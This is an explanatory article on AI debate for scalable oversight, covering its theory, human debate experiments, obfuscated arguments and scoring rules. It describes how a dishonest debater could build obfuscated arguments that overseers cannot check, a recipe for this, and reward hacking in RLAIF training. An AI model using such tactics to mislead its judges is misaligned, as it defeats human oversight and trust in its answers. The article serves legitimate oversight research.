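# Debate protocols for scalable oversight when both debaters are uncertain

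## What is AI debate, and how can both debaters be uncertain?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which one wins. Developers would use these decisions to train the systems to win, so the method works only if honesty is the winning strategy.

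Debate is the best-known proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) divides this problem into finding a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and checking the model during use to catch false assertions. Most of the theory of debate is about training.

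Developers need new training methods because current training relies heavily on people rating outputs, which rewards work that looks good to the rater. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Google DeepMind's alignment team measured the effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The team trained a language model on mathematics problems with another language model's verdicts as the only reward. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy, which the team checked against the correct answers, soon peaked and then fell.

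### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins by sorting tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one. Other tasks are harder still, because their answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but that criticism might itself be mistaken, and someone would then have to point out the mistake, and so on. Debate lets this exchange continue until a person can settle it.

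In AI debate, both debaters see the question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regarded as a question for experiment.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full reason for preferring one destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, including some about beaches, February temperatures and Hawaii, but the debate follows only one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree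 because each debater has a strong incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. Similarly, a novice can judge which of two Go masters is stronger by counting the score at the end of a game, even without being able to evaluate the moves.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a single transcript supports the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. The case for debate therefore depends on how the debaters behave at the end of training. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without running the debate.

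### One debate, step by step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to write large pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). A human expert could review each one in full, but this would be very expensive. Under debate, one AI system (Alice) writes the change and another (Bob) reviews it.

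Alice claims that her code change is correct. Bob replies that one function in it returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input and argues that it returns the right value. Bob disputes only one step of the trace, a call to an outside library function, which he claims does not behave as Alice assumed. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production environment, where the code will run, has a different version of the library from the one documented. The dispute now depends on a fact that the judge can look up. The judge checks the version and names the winner without having understood the rest of the code.

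The debate alternates between decomposition and recursion. In decomposition, a debater breaks a claim into subclaims. An agreed rule, called the aggregator, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. This rule is often AND, meaning that the claim is true if every subclaim is true. In recursion, the debaters pick one subclaim and argue over it in the same way.

The theory uses a more regular tree than a real code review would produce. Every claim has *q* subclaims (the width) and the recursion runs for *d* steps (the depth), so a fully expanded argument has *q* to the power *d* leaves at the bottom. For example, suppose Alice claims that a million-step computation is entirely correct. Her claim is true if the first half and the second half are both correct. Each half splits in the same way, so the width is 2, and it takes about 20 splits to reach single steps. The full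 tree has about a million leaves, but the debate visits only about 20 claims on its way down, and the judge rules on one leaf. Formal models treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that a protocol can only query, and a good protocol makes few queries.

Alice could in principle write out the whole tree and let the judge inspect any part of it, but this quickly becomes impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written out in steps that a person can judge. Recursion is attractive because Alice can leave nearly all of the tree unwritten.

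Researchers want a debate protocol to be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater with a true claim can win, so if Alice's code is correct, she can defend it whatever Bob does. It is sound if a debater with a false claim can be made to lose, so if Alice's code is broken, Bob can beat her. When debate provides the training signal, a lack of soundness is more dangerous than a lack of completeness, because it rewards bad answers instead of rejecting good ones.

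### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues studied which problems debate could solve if both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a judge for which optimal play yields the right answer, in a debate with polynomially many statements. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If such a judge checks the answer of a single system with no opponent, it can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

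The proof adds one statement at a time. Write H for the judge, who outputs 1 if Alice wins, and *Q* for the question. If Alice alone speaks, she wins when some statement *x* convinces the judge:

∃*x* H(*Q*, *x*) = 1.

If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*Q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

With *n* alternating statements the condition becomes

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*Q*, *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) = 1.

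By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has an H and a polynomial *n* that make this formula true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice therefore has a winning strategy exactly when "yes" is correct.

This argument places limits only on the judge. To choose *x*₀ well, Alice must know that she will have a good *x*₂ for each *x*₁ Bob might pick, and so on to the end, which amounts to solving the original problem. If a debate consists of 100 statements, each a yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, or about 10³⁰. The judge reads only one of these, but a perfect player may have to consider them all.

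A small prime-counting example from Barnes and colleagues illustrates the burden on Bob, the honest debater. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To support this, she has to overcount in some part of the range, and she claims 5 primes up to 10, where there are 4. Bob disputes that part. She must then place the extra prime somewhere within it, and claims two primes from 6 to 10. Only 7 is prime, and a judge can confirm this by checking five numbers. Bob wins because he can count the primes himself, so he knows at each step which part is false.

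Bob could not do this for large numbers. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count all primes of up to *n* bits. Their judge still does very little, only some addition and subtraction as the range halves and then a test of whether one number is prime. But the best algorithm they cite for finding the true count takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, so at 200 bits Bob would again need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

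Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who made no errors, and they offered the theorem as an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) later noted that assuming unlimited computing power limits where the framework applies, since the honest strategy may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Nobody had expected real models to do that. Barnes and Christiano recall in *Debate update* the hope that trained models would have clever internal representations of problems that look exponentially large to a person, and that debaters could explain just the parts a judge needed to see. After running debates between people, Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that this hope had been too optimistic.

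### What a debater may not know

Limited computing power can leave debaters uncertain in more than one way, and a remedy for one kind of uncertainty may not help with another.

A debater may know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. Suppose Alice argues that her pull request works. She and Bob have both seen enough programs to recognise that it will not, but neither can find the function responsible. Bob is right, but he still has to choose a function to dispute. If only one function in a thousand is broken, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument. The uncertainty here is logical, because Bob has all the code and could find the broken function with enough computing power. Without that power, he can only assign each function a small probability of being the broken one.

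A debater may also have only a probability to offer because the question is empirical. For example, published trials may suggest that a drug works, but some of them may be flawed, and reasoning can't replace the missing data. There may be no error to find in either debater's argument. Irving and colleagues anticipated this case and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments would show whether such debates work.

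A debater may also be sure of the facts but unsure how the judge will rule, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. This affects which points the debaters contest. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, who gains by raising any objection with a better chance of succeeding. The honest debater should contest an objection only if she is more likely to win that dispute than to win after conceding it. What the judge should infer from a concession then depends on how debaters decide whether to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The team had not resolved this circular problem.

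This doubt hardly arose in the one experiment in the 2018 paper. Two programs debated which digit an image showed, revealing pixels to a fixed neural network that acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the six pixels, it picked the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images. The debaters had full access to the network, which they would not have to a human judge, and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, so they could see in advance how it would respond.

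The protocols that follow mainly address the hidden flaw. Unlike the other two cases, it can arise even when the judge is perfect and the question is purely mathematical. An honest debater with limited computing power can still lose to an argument that both sides know is wrong, because the debater cannot find the flaw. Debaters in these protocols use probabilities mainly to express this predicament.

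### Why the debaters are equals

The theory generally assumes that the two debaters have about the same knowledge and computing power. Irving and colleagues explained that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. They also pointed out that developers can easily make the debaters equal by running both from the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The model then trains by debating itself, much as Go and chess programs have long trained by playing themselves. Developers can also let each copy read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. This should make an intentional lie trivial to discover, although the copy that discovers it may still be unable to refute it. Speaking first or last might still give one debater an advantage, but developers can measure that effect and offset it by running each debate twice with the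 order reversed.

Copies also share blind spots, so if Alice cannot find the flaw in her own argument, Bob probably can't either. With two copies, neither debater can outclass the other, but it is natural to expect cases where both are stuck.

In their formal model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) replace strict equality between the debaters with a relative measure. They set no absolute limit on what Alice can compute. Bob can call Alice's strategy as a subroutine, and they count how many calls he needs to hold his own against her. A protocol passes their test if that number stays modest however powerful the underlying model is.

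## Why does debate fail when neither debater can find the flaw?

Researchers first encountered this problem in debates between people. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people play the two AI systems. They wanted rules under which the honest debater would almost always win, and they tested each set of rules by having someone try to win with a false answer.

### Debates about physics

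Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

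Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose this target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline would not have shown. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters and invited people who were very good at deception to play against them.

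In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team then had each debater support an answer with two to four short claims, and narrowed the debate to one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it, whichever suited the claim under attack. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim was attacked later, so it can't adjust its definition to fit.

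In all these cases, the honest debater could see the trick and only needed a way to expose it. The next problem was harder because the honest debater couldn't see the flaw either.

The problem came up while Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Barnes could make this argument as the dishonest debater, and although she was fairly sure it was wrong, she couldn't point to the mistake when she played the honest one. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't find a flaw in it.

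Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to rule on one very small claim instead of weighing whole arguments, because they thought this was more likely to work in subjects the judge does not understand. The honest debater might still win without finding the flaw, because the perpetual motion argument is simpler and more convincing, but the judge would then have to weigh one whole argument against another.

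### The argument trees

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples as trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to show that something speeds up. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error in these trees without reading every node. Even at the first few branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

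Honest arguments were long and complicated too, so a judge who distrusted such arguments would also have distrusted honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest trees for comparison, each with about 30 nodes and less than half expanded. The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A third honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. It also contained a node that the honest debater would probably have lost for lack of a suitable Wikipedia quotation.

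Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would support her answer if true, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. She defends each claim in the same way, and repeats this until she has many small claims that all look reasonable.

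A version in formal logic shows how the error gets lost. Let F be a false statement, such as "2 + 2 = 5", and let A be a statement that neither debater can check, such as "a certain very distant digit of pi is even". Alice makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: claim 1 if the digit is odd, and claim 2 if it is even. Alice now picks another uncheckable statement, B, and supports claim 1 with two more claims:

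- If B, then A.
- If "if B, then A" is true, then A is true.

When A is true, both of these are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Alice splits claim 2 in the same way with a third statement, C. She now has four claims, and each has a one in four chance of being the only false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

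No judge would accept an argument about arithmetic that relied on the digits of pi. The physics trees are more worrying because their subclaims sound relevant.

### The primality example

The standard illustration of the problem comes from number theory, where a computer can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If *x* is a prime larger than 2, then dividing 2 to the power *x* − 1 by *x* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation does not show that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines the idea and runs quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder. No known algorithm does it in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

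RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits and two very large prime factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She and Bob have both run the Miller-Rabin test, so they both know that she is wrong, but neither can factor the number. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice only has to rule out factors up to that point. She picks a number *X* such that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is as likely to be below *X* as above it. She then claims:

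1. RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no factor from *X* up to the square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, so one of them must be false. Bob has to guess which one to dispute. Alice splits that claim in the same way, and he guesses again. After about a thousand splits, a single candidate factor remains. Bob's chance of having guessed right every time is roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the judge almost certainly finds a remainder when dividing RSA-2048 by the candidate, and rules for Alice.

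As Barnes and Christiano point out, if Bob could reliably tell which claim to dispute, he could factor RSA-2048 by following the false claims down to the factor. Alice's strategy takes almost no work, since she only has to name the points where she splits the range. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same strategy with *q* intervals at each step instead of two, and Bob still can't reliably tell which claim to dispute.

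Barnes and Christiano did not think that this particular argument would defeat a real debate. Bob can present the result of the primality test, along with a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake that she can't find. But, as Barnes explained to Filan, the proof is fairly short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors. The judge can therefore treat Alice's failure to find one as evidence that there is none. Bob's failure to find the factors doesn't count against him in the same way, because nobody should expect him to find them. He wins because he has a short argument for his side, which the honest debaters in the physics experiments often lacked.

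### What the judge sees

Suppose the judge is looking at a very long argument by Alice, in a field where true arguments are also very long. If her argument is sound, she honestly says a flaw is very unlikely. Bob, who is lying, says there must be one, though he can't tell where. If her argument is obfuscated, each says exactly the same thing as before, but now Alice is lying and Bob is telling the truth.

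Checking a single step hardly helps the judge, because every step in a sound argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. The judge could tell the two apart only by checking a large share of all the steps.

Barnes and Christiano describe the conditions under which debate fails in this way. Both debaters must know that the false argument's conclusion is wrong, and a few flawed steps must be enough to make the argument invalid. The argument must also be too large for any simple search to find a flaw. Since neither debater knows where the flaws are, the best honest reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. There must also be true arguments that look much the same, because they are long and depend on so many steps that a few errors would overturn them.

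Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This could be because the opponent might not have found it, because the honest debater can't be sure, or because the honest debater knows it only from experience. For example, people who have solved many mechanics problems may sense that an argument about forces is needlessly messy where one about energy would be simple, but they would find this hard to prove to a layperson in a debate.

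Later work, such as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, often considers only the worst case, in which just one of Alice's answers is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that her opponent can then do no better than guess at random. This case is easier to analyse, but it leaves out the true arguments that look just like the false one, and these are what make the problem hard for the judge. If the judge accepts such arguments, Alice can win with false ones, so the protocol is not sound. If the judge rejects them all, honest debaters lose with true ones, so the protocol is not complete.

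Barnes has said she always regarded obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also ignore true arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments among its requirements.

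### Why random checks are not enough

If Bob can't tell which subclaim is false, he can pick one at random. In a tree of width *q* and depth *d* with one flawed leaf, he picks the right branch with probability 1/*q* at each of *d* steps, so he reaches the flaw with probability 1/*q*ᵈ. With ten subclaims per step and six steps, his chance is one in a million. If Alice used this flawed argument throughout training, she would win 999,999 debates in every million, and training would reward her for making it.

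Repeating the debate helps only slowly. Bob has to check 500,000 different leaves to have an even chance of finding the flaw. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no flaw or exactly one. If there is a flaw, *k* random checks will miss it with probability 1 − *k*/1,000,000, so the judge needs to see about 947,000 correct leaves to be 95% sure that the argument is sound.

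A few more errors make little difference to the chance of finding one by random choice. As Barnes and colleagues explain, each random choice between two halves of an argument leaves about half of the errors behind. If an argument can be halved 20 times and contains eight errors, on average only one is still within reach after three choices, with 17 choices left to make. The chance of ending on an error is about 1 in 131,000.

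Barnes and colleagues show how this could happen in a counting problem that involves no cryptography. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals and have to estimate over longer ones, but happen to know the true total for one long interval. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high and adds 4 to her best estimate for each half. Bob's estimates are less precise than that, so he has to guess which half contains the larger error. At the next step, Alice's adjustment is only 2. By the time the interval is short enough to count, her figure for it is probably correct.

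Arguments that do not need every subclaim to be true can be just as fragile. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that has written a social science paper. Alice defends one of the paper's statistical assumptions by claiming that 50 of 99 published papers, a majority, support it. If she is wrong about even one of the 50, the majority is gone, so Bob has to check them all. If each of the 50 depended on 50 further claims in the same way, he would have 2,500 claims to check, and 125,000 one level further down.

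Random checks work when an argument's conclusion can be false only if many of its leaves are false. If at least a tenth of them must be false, 22 random checks will find a false leaf about 90% of the time when the conclusion is false, however large the tree is.

### What debaters with limited power can support

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must either be small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many flaws. In terms of complexity classes, they said that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

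MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may be lying, writes down a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers, with only a small probability of error. MA is therefore much like NP, except that the checking may be randomized. The 2018 theorem had covered all of PSPACE for debaters with unlimited computing power. With cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano had extended the result to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

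Suppose a true argument has a million steps, and a single error would overturn it. To trust the argument, the judge needs debaters who can check about a million steps. But debaters with that much computing power could write out the whole argument, and a model trained to imitate the human judge could read every step. The point of recursion was to let debaters follow a single path through the tree, but here they would gain nothing from doing so.

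This limit still allows debate to support arguments far too long for a person to read, as long as they are small compared with the computation that goes into training. Barnes and Christiano did not think this would be enough. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they can support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's reasoning may be short because it relies on concepts and instincts built up over years. Without these, the argument becomes much longer, and the expert may no longer be able to find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano expected the same of AI models, which learn many of their shortcuts from data.

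### Could the problem be rare in practice?

The 2020 evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments at will is suggestive but weak. Barnes and Christiano published example trees but did not measure how often such arguments beat a well-prepared honest debater. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could get good at making them. She was pessimistic herself but did not think others should necessarily be convinced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go somewhat further and say the experiments suggest that debaters are likely to end up obfuscating in some settings.

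In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol designed to address the problem. In a comment on their post, Barnes discussed several reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments might matter less than she had feared.

Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims. Barnes thought it "definitely plausible" that her method for constructing them would fail in general, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect this. The debater making the argument has to spread the probability of error thinly over many leaves, which is easy with the factors of a large number but may be difficult elsewhere.

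Another hope is that when honest debaters know something, they may usually have a fairly short argument for it that survives a few errors. Barnes answered that counterexamples are easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing example translations. The model may translate well, but there may be no short argument that a particular translation is correct. She allowed that such cases might be relatively rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

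A new protocol might also separate the two kinds of argument. Barnes thought this would require a way to tell whether a debate follows the debaters' own understanding, so that they would quickly locate any flaw. They could do this with the proof behind the primality test, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed step is right, but not with a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor.

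*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one way for Bob to show that Alice claims knowledge she doesn't have. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, so he can expose her if she confidently gives the wrong one. But he can do this only if he can make up problems that look exactly like the real one and whose solutions he knows. For some cryptographic puzzles, producing even one solved example is too hard. Alice could also admit that she doesn't know the answer, and the judge would then need some reason to believe that the original problem is equally difficult.

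Barnes did not think the new protocol should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, partly because she considered its stability condition very demanding. Later experiments have not settled how common the problem is. Irving replied that studies of scalable oversight since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect it, so the lack of reports is not good evidence that it is rare. He hoped for more debates between people and for datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether such judges get the right answer very reliably, since a protocol can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still often fail.

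## How should debaters be scored when they can only give probabilities?

Debaters who are unsure have to state probabilities, and the rules need a way to compare them. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had the judge pick the better side in the last round, and that side won the whole debate. This rule makes sense when one side is right and the other is wrong, but it rewards exaggeration when both sides are giving probabilities.

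### Why rewarding wins rewards overconfidence

In their December 2020 rules, Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and a dishonest rival says 99.99%, the rival's number is closer whenever the claim is true. The rival therefore wins 98% of the time, and a model trained to win as often as possible will learn to overstate its confidence.

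Barnes and Christiano's solution was to train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule, instead of their chance of winning. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if stating the probability she believes maximises a debater's expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability lowers it.

They chose the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what actually happened. If she believes that a claim is true with probability *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

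*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Honesty therefore gives the best expected score. Stating *p* instead of *q* costs her, on average,

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the example, the rival gains about 0.02 nats on the honest debater each time the claim is true, but loses about 5.3 nats when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the rival gains about 2 nats on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones, for a net loss of about 8.6 nats, or 0.086 per claim.

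Other proper rules penalize the same exaggeration much less. Under the quadratic score, where the penalty is the square of the error, the debater would lose only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic score, a debater who says 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount.

Debaters' probabilities are scored against the judge's ruling, so a proper scoring rule rewards them for honestly reporting how likely they think the judge is to accept a claim. This is a good guide to whether the claim is true only if the judge is reliable. If a judge accepts only 90% of claims of a certain kind, although 98% of them are true, a debater does best by saying 90%.

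### When one answer depends on another

Suppose Alice argues that if claims A and B are both true, Bob's answer to the main question is wrong. Bob is confident in his answer for other reasons, so he is sure that exactly one of the two claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he gives each a probability of 50%, he sounds like someone who considers them independent and sees a 25% chance that both are true, even though he sees no chance of that.

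Barnes and Christiano fixed this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones. When Alice writes a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that her answers to the previous ones are right. Bob can now say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

This lets Bob state what he knows, but it doesn't help him prove it. If the debate moves on to B, both debaters take A for granted, so if A was the false claim, Bob is attacking a true one. The recipe for obfuscated arguments relies on this, because after enough rounds the dishonest debater is either defending a true claim or free to assume many false ones.

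### Paying to continue

The rules must also specify which claim the debaters argue about next. If each debater chooses at random times, a dishonest debater can return to the same question on each of her turns, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can rule on.

To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small amount of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to do so. Stalling therefore lowers a debater's score every round, and so does arguing in a circle, because a debater who supports a claim with itself must keep giving up points without ever reaching something the judge can confirm.

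The score deducted for pursuing a disagreement also determines which disagreements are worth pursuing. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim 90% and her rival gives it 99%. If the judge could settle the claim at once, the honest debater would expect to outscore her rival by about 0.14 nats, so she should pursue the disagreement only if the deduction is smaller than that. The deduction therefore acts as a disagreement threshold, a gap between two probabilities above which a protocol treats the difference as an error to be ruled on.

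Under the quadratic score, the expected gain is the square of the gap, so a deduction of 0.0016 corresponds to a threshold of four percentage points, whatever the two probabilities are. Under the logarithmic score, the threshold depends on where the two probabilities lie. The gap between 50% and 54% gives an expected gain of only about 0.003 nats, but the gap between 96% and 99.99% gives about 0.2. With the same deduction, fairly wide disagreements about uncertain claims can therefore fall below the threshold while narrow ones about nearly certain claims exceed it.

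### Why a threshold misses a hidden flaw

A threshold works if debaters who disagree about the conclusion also disagree strongly about some step, but obfuscated arguments are built so that they don't disagree strongly about any step.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and its conclusion depends on every one. Bob knows that exactly one step is wrong but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being right, while Alice gives each 100%. With a threshold of four percentage points, no step counts as disputed, even though Alice is certain that the conclusion is true and Bob is certain that it is false. In an argument with *n* steps, the gap at each step can be as small as 1/*n*, so any fixed threshold fails once the argument is long enough.

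Conditional answers don't solve Bob's problem. If he assumes at each step that all the earlier ones are right, his doubt grows from 1% at the first step to certainty at the last, because a flaw that isn't in the first 99 steps must be in the hundredth. His disagreement at the last step is large enough to trigger any threshold, but when the judge checks that step, there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong with it.

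Lowering the threshold to half a percentage point would let Bob dispute the steps in this example. It would also let a dishonest debater dispute every step of a true argument by claiming 1% doubt about each, and the judge would have to tell 99% from 100%. In the honest argument trees from 2020, the widest gap at a leaf was about 100% against 96%, which suggests that judges can't be expected to make that distinction.

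Even at that gap, the judge has to be very sure of a true claim for the honest debater to win under the logarithmic score. Suppose "about 100%" means 99.99%, and the rules average the two possible scores using the judge's own probability that the claim is true. The honest debater gains 0.041 nats if the claim is true and loses 6.0 if it is false, so she wins only if the judge is more than 99.3% sure. A judge who is 98% sure of a true claim would give the point to the dishonest debater.

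The rules could drop the threshold and have the judge check a random step of every argument. The scoring rule would still favour Bob on average, but only slightly. If Alice gives each of her 100 steps 99.99%, Bob's expected gain is about 0.036 nats per debate. For an argument with a million steps and the same total doubt, it falls to about 0.0000036 nats. Bob would then lose a tiny amount in almost every debate and make it up only in the one in a million where the judge checked the flawed step. Training on this signal would take millions of debates and a judge who makes far less than one mistake per million rulings.

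Scoring rules can therefore lead debaters to report their doubts honestly, but they can't narrow those doubts down to one point for the judge to check. The 2025 prover-estimator debate protocol instead scores a debater for saying whether the other's probability is too high or too low.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., first released in November 2023) avoids the problem in another way, by using no recursion in its main protocols. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so she can't rest it on subclaims that nobody knows how to check.

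Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but having lawyers read each draft in full would make training far too expensive. The researchers wanted a protocol in which the number of passages a person must read doesn't depend on the length of the contract.

When the human judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is very short:

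1. Alice writes a transcript of the whole computation, with her prediction of the judge's answer wherever the instructions call for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and rules on it with at most one act of human judgment.

If Alice's transcript is correct, Bob has no error to point out. If its conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the computation himself. In a 100-step transcript, Bob may have to check all 100 steps to find the error, but the judge only has to check the step Bob identifies.

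The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater can refute a lie in time proportional to about *T* log *T*, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The 2018 theorem could not guarantee this. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

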